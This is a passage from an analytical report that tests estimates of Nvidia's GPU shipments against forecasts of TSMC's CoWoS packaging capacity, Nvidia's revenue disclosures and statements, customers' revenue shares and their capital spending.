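| July 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 93,000 | 90,000 |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | at least 120,000–130,000 | 100,000 |
| March 2026 | IDC | 125,000 | |
| May 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 120,000 | |
| June 2026 | Investors, via TrendForce's news service | 120,000–140,000 | |
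| July 2026 | Mizuho | 140,000 | 120,000 |
| July 2026 | Equipment makers, via DIGITIMES | above 130,000 | 110,000 |
| September 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 130,000 | 120,000 |

IDC and Mizuho give a monthly capacity for 2026 without saying that it applies to December, though that is the most natural reading.

Forecasts made in the same month usually differ by less than 10%, but Morgan Stanley raised its forecast by 40% in fourteen months. The spread between forecasters is therefore a poor measure of how wrong they might all be. Forecasters talk to many of the same suppliers, so they are likely to miss the same changes of plan.

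A lower forecast made in 2025 may have described TSMC's plans accurately at the time, because according to the equipment makers, TSMC originally planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and then expanded further. But DIGITIMES also misjudged demand. It expected weaker Nvidia orders to slow TSMC's expansion and considered a shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

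Forecasts for the end of 2027 have followed the same pattern. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley expected 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026). It raised this to 200,000 in May and kept that figure in September, when it also gave a first forecast of 260,000 for the end of 2028. The equipment makers consider 200,000 a minimum for 2027, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000. These estimates differ more than those for 2026, but TSMC had more time to change its plans for 2027.

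### World demand and Nvidia's share

Morgan Stanley's forecast of demand rose with its forecast of capacity. In early July 2025 it expected Nvidia to use 580,000 wafers in 2026, or 66% of the world total, which implies a total of about 880,000. By the end of that month it expected 595,000 out of 1.0 million, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). The May 2026 table listed 875,000 for Nvidia out of 1.48 million. Nvidia's expected use had risen by about half since early July 2025, while its share had fallen from 66% to 59%.

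In June 2026 the forecast for world demand fell slightly, to 1.39 million wafers, according to 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026), which gives no reason for the reduction. The article also gives a 2027 forecast of 2.69 million, nearly twice as many.

That number almost exactly matches the bank's capacity forecasts. In May it expected capacity, including that of packaging companies other than TSMC, to rise from 170,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 280,000 a year later. The average of those rates gives 2.70 million wafers over the year. Morgan Stanley's "demand" for 2027 may therefore be closer to an estimate of what suppliers can make than of what customers would buy without a shortage.

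The same article says that Nvidia's 2027 capacity for Blackwell and Rubin will reach 910,000 chips, up 40%. The figure is almost certainly in wafers, not chips. A 40% rise to 910,000 implies 650,000 in 2026, which is the number of wafers Morgan Stanley's May table lists for Nvidia for this kind of packaging at TSMC. If the figure were in chips, Nvidia would make fewer than a million of these GPUs in 2027, down from about 7.5 million in 2026. 910,000 wafers would yield 7.3 million packages if they were all Rubin.

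### Estimates that cover different things

Some forecasts appear to disagree because they cover different companies or products. In June 2025 DIGITIMES put world capacity for 2026 at 1.313 million wafers, well above Morgan Stanley's 1.0 million the following month. But 28% of the DIGITIMES total was "CoWoS-like" packaging by other companies, including a Chinese company that packages chips for Huawei, and excluding it leaves about 945,000 wafers. This fits DIGITIMES's forecast for TSMC, whose capacity would average about 79,000 wafers a month if it grew by 26% to reach 88,000 in December.

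In September 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast average capacity of 250,000 wafers a month in 2027. This figure is higher than TSMC's year-end rate of 200,000 because it includes other companies and rival technologies such as Intel's EMIB-T.

Bookings differ from capacity and from finished chips, because TSMC can deliver late and a customer can change its order. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026. Creative Strategies' figure of 650,000 is much lower, but it equals Morgan Stanley's number for Nvidia's main type of CoWoS at TSMC alone, so it and the DIGITIMES figure may cover different parts of Nvidia's orders.

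CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers, increasingly complicate the conversion from wafers to GPUs. They already account for 90,000 of Nvidia's 875,000 wafers in Morgan Stanley's table, and Mizuho raised its capacity forecast because of demand for server CPUs. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects CPUs to increase AMD's use of CoWoS and reduce Nvidia's share in 2027. GPU output will therefore probably grow more slowly than CoWoS capacity.

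In November 2026 TSMC's CoWoS lines were full and it was giving priority to AI accelerators, so CPU orders were moving to other packaging companies, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). A worldwide total therefore includes more CPUs than a TSMC total does. For accelerators, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that all designers together will ship 26 million high-end cloud chips in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them, or about 22 million.

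### The January 2025 dispute over Nvidia's orders

In January 2025 the bank Nomura reported that Nvidia had cut its orders for one type of packaging, CoWoS-S, by up to 80%. Morgan Stanley thought that Nvidia was switching to another type, CoWoS-L. Saleem reports in *Morgan Stanley* that the bank also thought AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weaker demand, and that Nvidia could convert this capacity to CoWoS-L.

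In CoWoS-S, the dies and memory sit on a single silicon interposer. SemiAnalysis explains that larger interposers are harder to handle and fail more often. CoWoS-L replaces the silicon interposer with an organic layer that contains small silicon bridges where chips need fast connections. Hopper used CoWoS-S, but Blackwell needs a very fast link between its two GPU dies and uses CoWoS-L. A steep fall in CoWoS-S orders was to be expected as Blackwell replaced Hopper, and did not by itself mean that Nvidia would make fewer GPUs.

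Huang gave much the same explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. He said Nvidia was still making Hopper chips with CoWoS-S but would move capacity to the newer CoWoS-L: "It's actually increasing capacity into CoWoS-L." TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) soon confirmed the change through a laboratory teardown of a B200.

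Later figures support Morgan Stanley on the main point. The bank's May 2026 table shows Nvidia's total CoWoS use rising from 200,000 wafers in 2024 to 425,000 in 2025. Morgan Stanley was a party to the dispute, but Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's use doubled, based on Nvidia's sales and inventories. Nomura may well have been right about CoWoS-S orders, but those orders were a poor guide to Nvidia's total production.

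Conversion probably contributed less to the growth in CoWoS-L capacity than Morgan Stanley's explanation suggested. According to the bank's later figures, TSMC's CoWoS-S capacity fell only from 23,000 to 20,000 wafers a month during 2025, while CoWoS-L rose from 6,000 to 40,000. Most of the increase therefore came from expansion.

The bank's table also appears to understate how much CoWoS-S Nvidia still used. It shows none at TSMC in 2025 and 20,000 wafers at Amkor, another packaging company. But Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of that year, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished them during 2025. At 27 chips per wafer, those H200s alone would have needed about 26,000 wafers.

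## Testing the estimates against Nvidia's filings and statements

Nvidia has occasionally announced how many GPUs it has shipped, and it gives revenue shares on its earnings calls. Outside estimates should match these figures, but some match only because analysts had already adjusted them to fit.

### Total GPUs shipped

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the most useful count in a speech on October 28, 2025. He said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells, and he put Hopper at 4 million GPUs over its "entire life", according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). Both figures exclude China, and the Blackwell figure counts dies, two to a package, so it equals 3 million packages.

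For the same period, Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 7% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% below his. These gaps partly offset each other, so the close match between the combined totals (6.84 million for Epoch and 7 million for Huang) overstates the model's accuracy.

Epoch AI's Hopper count also matches Nvidia's partly because Epoch AI adjusted its prices to fit. In January 2026 it fixed a bug that had made its model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the total to almost what it had been before. The $28,200 average price in the worked example for fiscal 2025 includes this adjustment.

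Huang's Hopper figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. He put total Hopper sales at 4 million GPUs and $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, but Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of compute revenue to Hopper. That would be 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000, which Huang could easily have rounded to 4 million. Some of the extra $26 billion may have come from other server parts or from the cheaper L40, though Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that L40 sales came close to $20 billion.

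The Blackwell gap is more informative about the model, because Epoch AI left it unresolved. Rounding can't explain it, since 2.54 million packages contain only 5.1 million dies. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but that would explain less than half of the gap, because moving enough revenue to bring Hopper down to 4 million would add only about 200,000 Blackwells.

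Prices probably account for much of the rest. At Epoch AI's central prices, the 2.54 million Blackwells it estimates would have brought in about $100 billion. If the same revenue came from 3 million, the average price would be about $33,000. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200, and more than a third of the Blackwells in its model belong to the more expensive B300 generation. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions that don't come in full racks than the model assumes.

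Huang was not entirely clear about which regions his figures covered. He first said that they left out "China and Asia", then said only that they excluded China, which is how Epoch AI reads them. If he did leave out the rest of Asia, Nvidia's true totals were higher and the Blackwell gap is wider. The summary printed above the transcript wrongly says that Nvidia "expects to ship" 6 million Blackwells in the first five quarters of production, when Huang said that it had already shipped them.

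In the same speech, Huang forecast 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin "GPUs" through 2026, or 10 million packages. That left 7 million packages to ship after October 2025. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026 corresponds to roughly 1.2 million to 1.5 million of them, depending on the price, which leaves about 5.5 million to 5.8 million for the rest of 2026. Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast, which started from packaging wafers, was 5.4 million for 2026. The bank made that forecast three months before the speech, so it can't have used Huang's figure, although the suppliers it drew on may have been working from the same Nvidia orders.

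By May 2026 the bank's figures implied about 7 million Blackwells and Rubins after packaging losses. Huang had also raised his outlook, from $500 billion of demand through 2026 to at least $1 trillion through 2027, in the March 2026 keynote published by Nvidia (2026). The new outlook is a much looser check on a count of GPUs because it is in dollars and covers another year.

Later statements about units have mostly concerned plans rather than deliveries. In May 2026 Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud business would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting that year, and that a new Google service could support up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave no shipment count or average system price when the first Rubin racks shipped.

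Nvidia has also changed how it counts Rubin GPUs. In March 2025 it called the planned rack the NVL144, after its 144 dies, but the rack went on sale as the NVL72, after its 72 packages. Anyone who uses a Rubin count needs to know whether it counts dies or packages, because the die count is twice as high.

### GPUs shipped to the largest cloud providers

A slide from Huang's March 2025 keynote allows a rare check on Omdia's customer figures. It gives 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers) in 2024. Huang introduced the chart as showing shipments and named the four as Amazon, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, according to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). Omdia's estimates for those companies total 975,000, a quarter less than Nvidia's figure.

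Rounding would explain only a little of this gap, since Omdia's total would still be 22% too low if the true figure was 1.25 million. Timing may explain more. Huang called the period "the peak year of Hopper", which could mean Nvidia's fiscal year, and Omdia published its figures before the end of December. If Omdia also counts a GPU when the buyer receives it, and Nvidia counts it when it ships to a server maker, some chips that Nvidia shipped in late 2024 would fall into Omdia's 2025 total.

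Nvidia's revenue suggests that 1.3 million GPUs is closer to the true number than Omdia's 975,000. At $28,200 each, 975,000 GPUs would have cost $27.5 billion. If the four companies also bought half of the $11 billion of Blackwells that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their purchases would come to about 32% of the year's compute revenue. The same calculation with 1.3 million GPUs gives 41%. Nvidia said that cloud providers accounted for about 45% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July 2024 and 50% in the quarter to January 2025.

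So Omdia probably undercounted these buyers' GPUs, or used a narrower definition than Nvidia did. Its estimate of Nvidia's share of total server spending fitted Nvidia's revenue well, which suggests that Omdia erred more in dividing the GPUs among customers than in estimating the total. If Omdia missed the same proportion of GPUs at each company, Microsoft received about 647,000 in 2024 instead of 485,000. But Nvidia published only a combined figure for the four companies, and any of them could have received a disproportionate share of the missing GPUs.

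The slide also shows 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far" in 2025. According to a note, Nvidia counts two GPUs per chip, so this is 1.8 million packages. The Blackwell figure is almost three times the Hopper figure as shown, but 38% higher when both are counted in packages. Elsewhere in the presentation, Nvidia counts each package as one GPU, describing a rack as having "72 Blackwell GPUs".

The Blackwells on the slide were orders, although the slide doesn't label them as orders and Huang had just been talking about shipments. He clarified this to financial analysts the next day, according to *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (Cherney, Bajwa and Kachwala, 2025). The orders excluded Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups. Nvidia could not have delivered 1.8 million packages by then. The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue it had reported up to late January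 would have paid for only about 330,000, even at $33,000 each.

### Customers' shares of revenue

Nvidia's filings identify its largest customers by letters, such as "Customer A". Suppose a server maker accounts for 15% of Nvidia's revenue and builds racks for Microsoft and Amazon. The server maker is a direct customer, while Microsoft and Amazon are indirect customers. If Microsoft also buys from two other server makers, its purchases are spread across three direct customers, and no single entry shows its total. Adding the shares of direct and indirect customers would count the same revenue twice.

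For the same reason, the filings can't show where a chip ended up. Nvidia records a sale to the first buyer, and someone may later resell the chip or smuggle it into China. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips. Huang's totals outside China presumably include any smuggled chips that Nvidia first sold elsewhere.

Nvidia's filings offer some support for the 19% figure for Microsoft, because UBS derived its fiscal 2024 estimate from Nvidia's disclosures. But Nvidia did not confirm that the customer was Microsoft.

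Nvidia's comments on earnings calls are more useful for testing analysts' estimates of the buyers' combined share. Epoch AI assumes that these comments include purchases made through server makers, since direct sales alone would greatly understate how much Nvidia depends on the buyers.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's category | Share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | about 45% |
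| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |

Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, the same four that Huang named in March 2025. This excludes Meta, which counts only in the last row. The analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for 21% of data center revenue in 2024, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Adding about 5% for Oracle brings the total to 42%, which is 3 to 8 points below what Nvidia reported.

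Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle to fit the 2025 disclosures. For the quarter to January 2026, it then scaled down the shares of all five companies until they totalled 53%. Because Epoch AI adjusted its recent shares to match Nvidia's statements, the match is not evidence that it divided the total correctly among the companies.

Nvidia's statements aren't always consistent either. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang said that the top five hyperscalers made up 60% of Nvidia's business, weeks after the company reported slightly over 50% for the January quarter. The difference equals about $6 billion of that quarter's data center revenue. He may have been describing a longer period or speaking loosely.

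### Meta's plan and capital spending

In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year. Omdia's estimate of its purchases is again lower, at 224,000, or about a third below the plan. Meta never confirmed whether it met the target, so this is a weaker test than the comparison with Nvidia's count for the cloud providers. If Omdia undercounted Meta's purchases by the same proportion as the cloud providers', Meta bought about 299,000 GPUs, which is much closer to the plan.

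Epoch AI also compares its estimates with the companies' capital spending. It multiplies Nvidia's data center revenue by a company's assumed share of it and checks whether the result is a believable part of what the company spent. This works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. It works less well for Google, which spent heavily on data centers for its own chips, and for Amazon, whose total includes warehouses.

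Nvidia's data center revenue was about $194 billion in fiscal 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025. The table shows what different shares imply.

| Company, 2025 | Assumed share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Implied Nvidia purchases | Share of the company's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | $41 billion | 37% |
| Microsoft | 18% | $35 billion | 32% |
| Meta | 13% | $25 billion | 35% |
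| Meta | 11% | $21 billion | 30% |

These results are all plausible, so the test can rule out only large errors. Epoch AI reasonably raised Meta's share for 2025 because keeping it at 11% implied that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending had fallen that year, when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. But when Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both lower than the shares it uses.

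### Whether TSMC could have packaged the chips

Epoch AI checks its GPU estimates by converting them into CoWoS wafers and comparing the result with world CoWoS capacity. If the estimates were far too high, they might require more packaging than the industry could provide. Because GPUs ship eight weeks after packaging, Epoch AI assigns two thirds of the packaging for each quarter's shipments to the previous quarter and one third to the same quarter.

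Epoch AI also has to include chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of this to GPUs and assumes that about 70% of the unfinished ones had reached the packaging stage.

Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing that value by a selling price would give far too few chips. Three quarters of the finished goods is $6.6 billion. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, so that amount would correspond to about 1 million GPUs, whereas dividing by a selling price of $40,000 would give only 165,000. The real number depends on the mix of products, which included a large stock of unsold H200s.

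The GPU estimates fit within TSMC's CoWoS capacity. They imply that the four big chip designers together used over 90% of it in 2025, which is high but possible when packaging is scarce. This comparison can't settle the disagreement over Blackwell, though, because Huang's count of 3 million would probably fit too. Raising Epoch AI's count from 2.54 million to 3 million would take about 35,000 more wafers at Morgan Stanley's 14 packages per wafer, or roughly 5% of the year's capacity.

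The inventory data in this test come from Nvidia's accounts, but the capacity figures come from the same kind of industry estimates as those in the previous section. If those estimates were 10% too high, Epoch AI could overcount GPUs by a similar amount without the test revealing it.

### Nvidia's new revenue categories

The revenue method requires Nvidia's compute revenue, which could become harder to find because of changes to the company's reporting in fiscal 2027. When Nvidia (2026) introduced new customer categories in May 2026, it still reported $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking, but "under the previous sub-markets". The headline breakdown for the next two quarters was by type of customer.

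An analyst who has only that breakdown must guess how much of the revenue came from networking. Data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so compute revenue would be $91.5 billion if networking made up 15% of the total and $80.7 billion if it made up 25%. At $45,000 per GPU, the difference is about 240,000 GPUs.

CPU revenue can also distort estimates of GPU shipments. In May, Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue that year. Some of those CPUs go into racks alongside GPUs, so estimates based on rack prices already account for them. Analysts need to subtract revenue from CPUs sold separately before dividing by the price of a GPU. Counting the whole $20 billion as GPU sales would add more than 400,000 GPUs to an estimate.

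The new Hyperscale category is also a poor substitute for the earlier statements about large cloud providers. It brought in $48.7 billion of the $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and $60.1 billion, or 56%, in the quarter to October. The growth rates that secwatch.observer gives for the October quarter imply a share of about 69% a year earlier. Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' share at just over 55% for 2025. If that is right, the category included about $7 billion from other companies in the October 2025 quarter.

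Nvidia's reclassification of one customer can also hide the trend. By October 2026 Hyperscale's share was 56%, slightly above the 54% first reported for the January quarter but 12 points below the revised figure of 68%.
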